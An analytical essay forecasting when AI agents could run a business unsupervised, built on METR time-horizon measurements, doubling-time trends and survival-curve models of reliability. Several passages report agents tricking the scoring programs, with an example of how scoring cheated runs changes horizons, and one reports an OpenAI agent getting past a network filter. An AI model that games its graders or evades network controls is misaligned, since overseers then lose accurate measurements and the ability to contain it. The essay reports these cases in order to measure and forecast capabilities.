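# Forecasting when AI agents can run businesses unsupervised from the growth of task horizons

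## What a task horizon measures and what running a business unsupervised means

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called a scaffold, that lets the model act on a computer. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. Since March 2025, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) has published measurements of the length of tasks that agents can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR calls this measure the time horizon, also known as the task horizon. For the best agents, it has doubled every few months, from about two seconds in 2019 to about twelve hours in early 2026.

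Task horizons have grown from seconds to minutes to hours, so people may extrapolate the trend to weeks and months, the timescale of running a business. This raises the question of whether the trend can be used to predict when an agent could run a business for that long without supervision.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) extended the trend to a task of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because Richard Ngo had argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would also surpass humans at founding startups. They add in a footnote that their forecast covers only software tasks, which makes it a much weaker claim than Ngo's. According to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, influential forecasters go further and infer that by 2027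 agents should complete on their own tasks that would take a person years. Naam thinks the inference fails, because data from inside OpenAI and Google point to far shorter tasks in real work.

### How METR measures the horizon

METR starts from a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite. Version 1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three sources (METR, 2026). Sixty-six are single steps that take a person seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 157 come from a collection called HCAST and take a person from about a minute to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading back-test run thirty times faster. The last five, from RE-Bench, are eight-hour problems in machine-learning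 research, such as repairing a language model whose internal table of words someone has shuffled. Every task comes with a program that scores the result.

To measure how long each task takes, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, with bonuses for success and speed. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. This excludes failed attempts, which are common. On HCAST, Kwa and colleagues got 286 usable timings from roughly 460 attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and found horizons 28 to 47% longer. Where METR has no usable human timing, a researcher estimates the length instead. This affects the longest tasks most, as METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

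The agent then attempts each task several times (currently six, about eight in the original paper), and each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

What remains is to turn a few hundred success rates into one number. METR fits a curve to them, with the probability of success falling as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

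Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A horizon is therefore a point on a fitted curve, and it can differ from the longest task an agent has finished. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* inaccurately describes the score as the longest task a model can complete, but gives the correct procedure a few lines later.

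### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) examined in detail the result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The fitted curve crosses 50% at 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, which corresponds to a slope β of about 0.6. With that 50% horizon and slope, the formula predicts a success rate of about 82% on a one-hour task, 56% on an eight-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task. Other models' horizons also shrink sharply when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, on the older suite, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

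The twelve-hour figure is imprecise. METR puts the usual uncertainty at a factor of two in both directions. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, the figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. When METR instead counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the change improved the model's results. Without the occasional failure on trivial tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, and the steeper curve crossed 50% earlier. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points to a similar oddity in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes although it solved nearly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It had solved none of the tasks between two and four hours long, which pulled the curve down.

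Succeeding half the time can mean reliably completing some tasks and reliably failing others, rather than having an even chance on each. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements and answers to common questions, reports that on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like that in a shop would fail at some duties however often it tried.

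Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans increases from two to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder beyond that. Extending the task horizon from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger advance than extending it from three minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

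Other models have since surpassed Opus 4.6. By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. This description comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

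### Human time is not running time

A twelve-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it would take a person. METR rejects the most common misreading, that the agent can work alone for twelve hours. When an agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, because it often writes in one go what a programmer would write in stages. An agent can also spend weeks answering simple emails one after another without having a long horizon, because METR does not count a series of separate small jobs as one big one.

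Running a shop involves calendar time as well as human labour time and the agent's computing time. If an owner wants the shop to run for three months and the work would occupy a full-time human manager, it amounts to three work months, or 501 hours of human labour. If the shop would need only two hours of attention a day, the total is about 180 hours. The agent's computing time might be a small fraction of either figure. Only the human labour can be compared with a task horizon, and that comparison still requires an argument that a single task length can describe three months of shopkeeping.

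METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. One reason is that the professionals who set the task lengths had no prior context for each problem. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, who do not know what was discussed in earlier meetings or why the code is written as it is.

Kwa and colleagues timed maintainers and outside contractors on a few real issues from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Adding simple comments across ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93, and the agents available at the time failed at it in all 30 runs. Agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but well below what the maintainers' times would predict. This is a tiny sample from one codebase, but taken at face value, it implies that an insider could do a twelve-hour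 task in between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

Running a shop takes a lot of insider knowledge, such as which supplier delivers late and which regular customer always pays in the end. An agent with a one-month horizon might pick up this context as a new employee does. Kwa and colleagues chose the one-month mark partly because new employees start to produce value at around that point. The 1.1 suite had no task over 30 hours, so it could not test whether agents learn this way.

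METR gives two other reasons. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons to vary greatly between fields. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check.

### What would count as running a business

Unsupervised operation means running a business for a stated period with no human correcting the agent's decisions or rescuing it. People may still do physical work on the agent's instructions. The definition covers what the agent is able to do, not whether the law, a bank or an owner would allow it. Before predicting a date, a forecaster has to specify the period, the kind of business, the standard of success and the human help allowed.

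The longer an agent runs a business, the more mistakes have time to surface. A shop can look healthy for a week while unsold stock ages in the back room and a tax deadline approaches. How much can go wrong also depends on the kind of business. An agent running a vending machine has to manage prices and refills, while one running a restaurant also has to deal with cooks quitting.

Definitions of running a business unsupervised differ most in their standard of success. Staying solvent is a weak standard, because a shop with enough cash stays solvent for a month even if the agent does nothing. Profit is a better standard, but it depends on the market as well as the manager, and a capable person can lose money in a bad location. Requiring the agent to match a competent manager accounts for the market, but it takes a competent manager in a comparable shop to make the comparison. Each of these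 standards also needs a probability of success. METR's headline number uses 50%, and an agent that succeeds in half of its attempts is a different product from one that succeeds in 99 of 100.

Human help is the easiest condition to leave vague. A later METR note by one of the horizon paper's main authors gives two possible meanings of a three-year horizon: the AI could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or it could do the job completely alone. According to the note, the task suite doesn't settle which is meant, because none of its tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. It can also be hard to tell whether an agent running a shop is working alone. If it orders 400 loaves for a Monday and the stockroom worker calls to ask whether it meant 40, a human has corrected its decision.

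Here are two definitions that both fit the phrase "an agent runs a business unsupervised".

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | One year |
| Business | Online shop for printed shirts; a contractor prints and ships them | Grocery with staff and perishable stock |
| Success | Cash left at the end, in half of attempts | Profit no lower than a competent manager's, in four attempts out of five |
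| Human help | The contractor, plus an owner who answers factual questions | Staff who carry out instructions and give no advice |

Suppose that the whole period counts as one task and that horizons measured on software apply unchanged to retail. If the shirt shop would need an hour of a person's attention a day, it is a 30-hour task, and the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 has to double 1.3 times to reach it. The grocery is a task of twelve work months, or about 2,000 hours, at 80% reliability. The 80% horizon is a little over an hour, so it has to double nearly eleven times. At four months a doubling, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, the horizon reaches the shirt shop in the summer of 2026 and the grocery in 2029. The same trend line therefore gives dates about three years apart for the two businesses, and neither date is a forecast, because both assumptions are doubtful.

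Using the doubling of task horizons to forecast when an agent can run a shop for three months therefore depends on several conditions. The measured horizon has to be roughly right and has to keep growing. An even chance of completing one task has to become a good chance of lasting the three months. Three months of shopkeeping has to correspond to some length of task, whether one long task or many short ones. Skill at software has to carry over to buying, pricing and selling, and agents that succeed on tidy, machine-scored tasks also have to succeed when dealing with customers, suppliers and cheats. Finally, agents in simulated and real shops have to do about as well as forecast.

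## How fast task horizons have grown and how firm the trend is

A horizon that doubles at a steady pace follows a simple formula. If H0 is the horizon at a starting date t0, and D is the doubling time, the horizon at a later date t is

H(t) = H0 × 2^((t − t0)/D)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of twelve hours in February 2026. The horizon a year later would be 96 hours if horizons double every four months, or 39 hours if they double every seven months.

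An error in the starting horizon, H0, shifts every forecast date by the same amount. If the true value was six hours instead of twelve, each date comes one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time, D, matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. METR has published doubling times of both 89 and 196 days. Over two years, the first multiplies the horizon by about 300 and the second by 13.

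Most of the values below come from the table that METR released with version 1.1 of its suite in January 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
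| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (date of test) | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The values up to Opus 4.5 predate March 3, 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the curve fit that favours gentler slopes. METR says the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, so it moves forecast dates by about a month.

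### Why the starting date changes the answer

METR calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the best models' horizons. The slope depends on which models are included.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
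| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row of the version 1.1 column still uses old measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because METR did not test them again.

The horizons behind these lines rose unevenly. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon went from two seconds to three and a half minutes, doubling about every seven months. It hardly moved over the next 14 months, when GPT-4o scored only about five minutes on the new suite. Nine months after that, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. A line that starts in 2024 is therefore steeper than one that starts in 2023, because it leaves out most of the flat stretch.

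The 89-day figure describes only the steep stretch. It rests on few models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. Anyone who forecasts with it assumes that whatever ended the flat stretch in 2024 is still in effect and that no new flat stretch is coming.

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from its original suite to version 1.1, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones steepened the trend, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with mostly the same models. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the new suite is better overall.

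Part of the jump in 2024 could come from the unit of measurement. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, as Fithian found, a small improvement in a model could quickly raise its horizon from two minutes to 30. Horizons crossed that range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But this cannot explain the twelvefold growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which took a little under a year and happened well above that range.

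Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the horizons more than the trend. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every model's horizon would double, but the ratios between models, and so the doubling time, would stay the same. ErnestScribbler analyzed the human data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time, although an error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

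An error that grows with task length is more serious. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. In a note, one of the horizon paper's main authors at METR describes a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham, that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks would distort the acceleration seen in 2025. If those estimates were twice the true lengths, and this had doubled the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 but not changed that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the corrected doubling time between the two models would be over six months. The published values give less than four.

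Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around the four months that Newsroom America gives, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, points to a similar figure. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to a rise of about five ECI points among the models METR had measured. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, these rates correspond to doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months.

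The five-point rule may not hold for models beyond METR's range. Still, four months is the best single value for D because it fits both the index and METR's own figures since 2023. Three and seven months are reasonable outer cases.

### Where the measurements run out

To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. For the latest models, the suite has few longer ones. Of its 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon extends to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The part of the interval beyond that task's length depends entirely on the shape of the fitted curve.

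Version 1.1 of METR's task suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. For Opus 4.6, released days later, the upper end was again high, at 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On May 8, METR added the entry for Claude Mythos Preview together with its warning about values above 16 hours. Given that entry, the true horizon of Mythos could be 20 hours or 60.

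Agents that trick the scoring program add to the uncertainty. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and human reviewers correct the scores where necessary. In June 2026, METR gave three task-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating, and did not consider them robust.

How METR scores cheating matters a great deal at the top of the range, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It does the work honestly twice, cheats twice and fails twice. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR drops those runs, and 67% if cheating counts as success. If all tasks of about that length went the same way, and the agent's curve were as shallow as Opus 4.6's, its 50% horizon would be 6, 20 or 63 hours respectively. The highest figure is more than three doublings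 above the lowest, or over a year of progress at four months a doubling.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for judging unsupervised work, since an owner gains nothing from an agent that fakes the accounts. But it could understate ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had been unavailable.

METR's measurements became patchier after May. By August its page still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. In September, METR (2026) ran a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days. One task was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks are too few to fit a reliable horizon, though they can reveal a good deal about a model.

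In November, METR responded to the measurement ceiling with an update by Kinniment and colleagues. Its title describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary, exponential growth continues for some capabilities, but judgment lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update's longer tasks may well give METR usable estimates above 16 hours again, but those estimates will be based on a different mix of work from version 1.1, and changing the tasks has already shifted the trend once.

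### Arguments that growth will speed up

The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now helps to build AI. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much it helps. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called this share very uncertain.

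In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study, thinks the help to individual researchers must be much larger than twofold. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these two inputs matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster.

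If better models keep raising that number, each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the previous one. Infinitely many doublings would then take a finite time, D/(1 − r) months. If D is four months, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months with r at 0.9, or after 80 months with r at 0.95.

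In the note, the METR author accepts that growth will probably become faster than exponential at some point, since a fully general AI could handle tasks of any length, but warns that estimates of r are close to guesswork. In the model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the equivalent setting can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

Much of the evidence for a speed-up is not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and adds that METR needs Anthropic's cooperation for access. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help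 competitors.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the released models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and the same growth rate before and after it. The evidence for faster growth depends on including Anthropic's unreleased models. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

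METR disagrees about computing power. According to Infobae, it was confident that faster growth in this input did not cause the speed-up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's view that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR also conceded that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison, and that its index covers tasks that are easy to check.

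The important limitation for the task horizon is that this is one company's index. If the whole field sped up as much as Anthropic did, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14.

### Arguments that growth will continue or slow

METR's case for a steady exponential rests mostly on how well an exponential fits the data. For models from 2019 to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR did not fit an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because the early part of such a curve contains almost no information about where it will level off. The data therefore show no slowdown so far, but they don't rule out one soon. The comparison also ends before most of the recent acceleration.

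Those who expect a slowdown think the fast doublings came from a one-off gain. In 2024, AI companies began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards the correct solutions. At first this took a small share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it tenfold at little cost. Once it takes a large share, another tenfold increase requires far more chips. They therefore expect the doubling time to drift back towards seven months as the gain runs out.

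Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computing, emphasizes a different source of recent gains, the extra computing that models use while they work on a task. If that was the main driver, progress should also soon return to its earlier pace, because each further gain of this kind makes tasks more expensive to run. Cost also matters in the longer run, since computing power for AI has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and continuing at that rate beyond 2030 would take trillions of dollars.

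Even if the doubling time returned to seven months, the gains already made would remain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months produce horizons about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven months. Neither the ECI nor OpenAI's version of it shows the slowdown yet. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic in algorithms, computing power or data for the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the study and it had little confidence in the conclusion.

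The best evidence of slower growth comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how often the company's agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four rates, with each band of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16.

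A fit to two points a month is crude, and the 80% values lie well outside the bands OpenAI reported. But the result agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. The mix of tasks may also have changed. iXBT, citing OpenAI's own caveats, notes that researchers may give better agents harder jobs, which would hide some of the improvement. The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% one to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a business, and METR based its view that the two grow at similar rates on its own task suite.

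The training pauses of 2026 have less bearing on D. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* describes a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning in August, and in September the company stopped training its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter. A pause that stops all progress for two weeks delays every later date by two weeks, or about an eighth of a doubling when the doubling time is four months. By November OpenAI's researchers were already discussing the ideas behind a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A lasting agreement between companies or governments to slow development, by contrast, could lengthen every doubling.

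### How earlier forecasts turned out

The slow trend has already produced one prediction that was too low. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of one hour in February 2025, a doubling time of 196 days predicts 3.4 hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and even the bottom of its interval is above the prediction. In January 2026, shortly before that result, the METR author still described the long-run doubling time of six to seven months as the paper's most important number and wrote that the paper had done well on it.

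On January 14, 2026, before joining METR, Cotra predicted the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by year-end, but she raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth looked faster. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of twelve hours within weeks. Cotra did not take the number literally because it was based on so few long tasks, but she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026. She also argued that growth might speed up because people can split very long projects into parts, so the difference between a one-month and a two-month project may be smaller than the difference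 between a one-hour and a two-hour task.

From Opus 4.6's level, task horizons would reach about 70 hours at the end of 2026 if they doubled every four months, and about 130 hours if they doubled every 89 days. Cotra's revised figure lies between the two. The closest thing to a check is an estimate that Naam reports from Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's capability index to put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours. If he is right, Cotra's first median was too low, and her revised figure was higher than models had reached at the time of his estimate.

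Other forecasters have aimed too high. In 2025, the AI Futures Project's fast scenario had agents completing software tasks several months long by late 2026, whereas Todd estimates about a quarter of a work month.

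## From an even chance on one task to months without failure

A work month of 167 hours is fourteen times as long as Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about twelve hours, and a business owner would want much better than even odds. To estimate when agents will have a good chance of completing a month's work, a forecaster has to assume how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. The simplest starting point is to treat the month as one long task that the agent either completes or fails, although a real business may survive some mistakes.

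Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, offers several ways to describe the fall. Its central quantity is the survival function S(t), the probability that something has not failed by time t. It starts at 100% and never rises. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of time, given no failure so far. A car tyre's hazard rate rises as it wears out. The hazard rate of a batch of new electronic parts often falls, because the defective parts break in the first few days and the sound ones remain.

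For agents, t is the length of a task in human working time, S(t) is the success rate on tasks of that length, and H is the 50% horizon.

### The half-life model

Toby Ord proposed the simplest survival curve, one with a constant hazard rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that it explains METR's results about as well as METR's own curve does. Its formula is

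S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so H is the agent's half-life. If H is 12 hours, the agent succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks, 25% of 24-hour tasks and 12.5% of 36-hour tasks. Its chance of failing in the next hour is 5.6%, whether it has just started or has worked for 100 hours without failing.

Such a curve arises when a task is a chain of steps and failing any step ends the attempt. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability q, the whole task succeeds with probability q^n. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a chain of a thousand steps 37% of the time. Dividing the task differently doesn't change its difficulty, so a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row, or as one 20-minute task followed by forty 1-minute tasks. This also explains how an agent can manage a day's work but not two days' work. If it has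 a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday.

Under the half-life model, the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Using METR's published doubling time at that point, seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon.

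Ord's evidence was suggestive, and he left a proper statistical comparison to others. He drew constant-hazard curves over METR's charts for six agents. They fit the data better than METR's curves for some agents and worse for others, but used one adjustable parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, while METR measured a ratio of 0.25.

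Ord also noticed that people did not fit the model. The professionals in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would succeed on 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the chart combined results from people of different abilities.

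Later agents also deviate from the half-life model. Under that model, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of twelve hours would imply an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, but METR's curve puts it at about 1.2 hours.

### Hamilton's case for a falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, reanalyzed METR's data with the Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

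S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

The hazard rate rises over the course of a task if the shape parameter k is above 1, as it does for a wearing tyre, and falls if k is below 1. At k = 1 the rate is constant and the formula reduces to the half-life model. At k = 0.6, the rate drops by about a quarter each time the completed length doubles.

Hamilton estimated k for each model and found that it was below 1 for all of them. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for the human professionals. This suggests that a person who understands a task well enough to get through its beginning rarely fails later, while agents keep making random mistakes for longer.

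Better models had much lower hazard rates overall, but Hamilton found no link between k and model size. In newer data he added in February, the overall scale of the hazard for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 was similar to that of humans, but their k still differed. If this holds, progress stretches the curve without changing its shape, and agents do not fail in a more human-like way as their horizons grow. Hamilton was cautious about this result because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, and the weaker models failed so early that their k was hard to measure.

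Ord accepted the criticism within days. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably have no constant half-life. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. That pattern should have produced a low, more human-like k, but the estimate was about the same as for other agents.

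The web version of Ord's half-life essay makes a point that still holds despite Ord's later change of mind. Lowering the hazard rate by some factor at every point of a task lengthens the horizons at all success rates by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. Conversely, if the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, the hazard rate is halving at every point with each doubling. If the 80% horizon lags, as in OpenAI's figures for real research tasks, the shape of the curve is changing, and a forecast that stretches the curve without changing its shape will be too optimistic about reliability.

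### METR's curve and its slope

METR's curve, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β), is log-logistic. Its hazard rate also falls as tasks get longer, as long as the slope β is no more than 1. The curve is easiest to understand through odds. An 80% chance of success is odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of those odds, the log-odds, is 1.39. Every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by the same amount, β × ln 2, or about 0.69β.

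Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of about five corresponds to a β of 0.866, so the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. Opus 4.6 has a shallower curve. Zhao (2026) refitted it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* and found a β of 0.606, so its log-odds fall by only 0.42 per doubling.

β and the Weibull k are not interchangeable, though they are easy to confuse because several of these numbers are close to 0.6. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, a log-logistic curve through those two points has a β of 0.86, and a Weibull curve through them has a k of 0.7.

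A test by METR gives some reason to prefer the typical slope to the one fitted to Opus 4.6 alone. METR compared how well different curves predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best. Estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information. The unusual slope of Opus 4.6 may therefore be partly due to chance in which tasks it failed.

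### What the curves imply for one work month

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of twelve hours and faces a task that takes one work month. The table gives its chance of success on each curve, and the 50% horizon an agent would need to complete such a task 80% or 99% of the time.

| Curve | Success over one month if H is 12 hours | H needed for 80% success | H needed for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
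| Half-life | 0.006% | 520 hours | 11,500 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3.5% | 1,100 hours | 194,000 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (human) | 16% | 3,600 hours | 15.6 million hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.866 (typical) | 9% | 830 hours | 34,000 hours |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.606 (Opus 4.6) | 17% | 1,640 hours | 330,000 hours |

For an even chance of success over the month, every curve requires the same 50% horizon, 167 hours. The required horizons spread apart as the standard rises. Excluding the human k, they lie within a factor of about three at 80% and almost thirty at 99%. To reach 99%, the half-life model requires a horizon of 11,500 hours, which is less than six years of one person's work, while the Weibull curve with k at 0.6 requires 194,000 hours, nearly a century. Starting from twelve hours, that is ten doublings for the half-life model and fourteen for the Weibull curve, with the typical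 log-logistic at eleven and a half. The choice of curve can therefore move a forecast date by more than a year.

The results also depend on the value of k within Hamilton's range. At k = 0.9, the chance of lasting the month is only 0.06%, but 99% reliability requires a horizon of 18,000 hours instead of 194,000.

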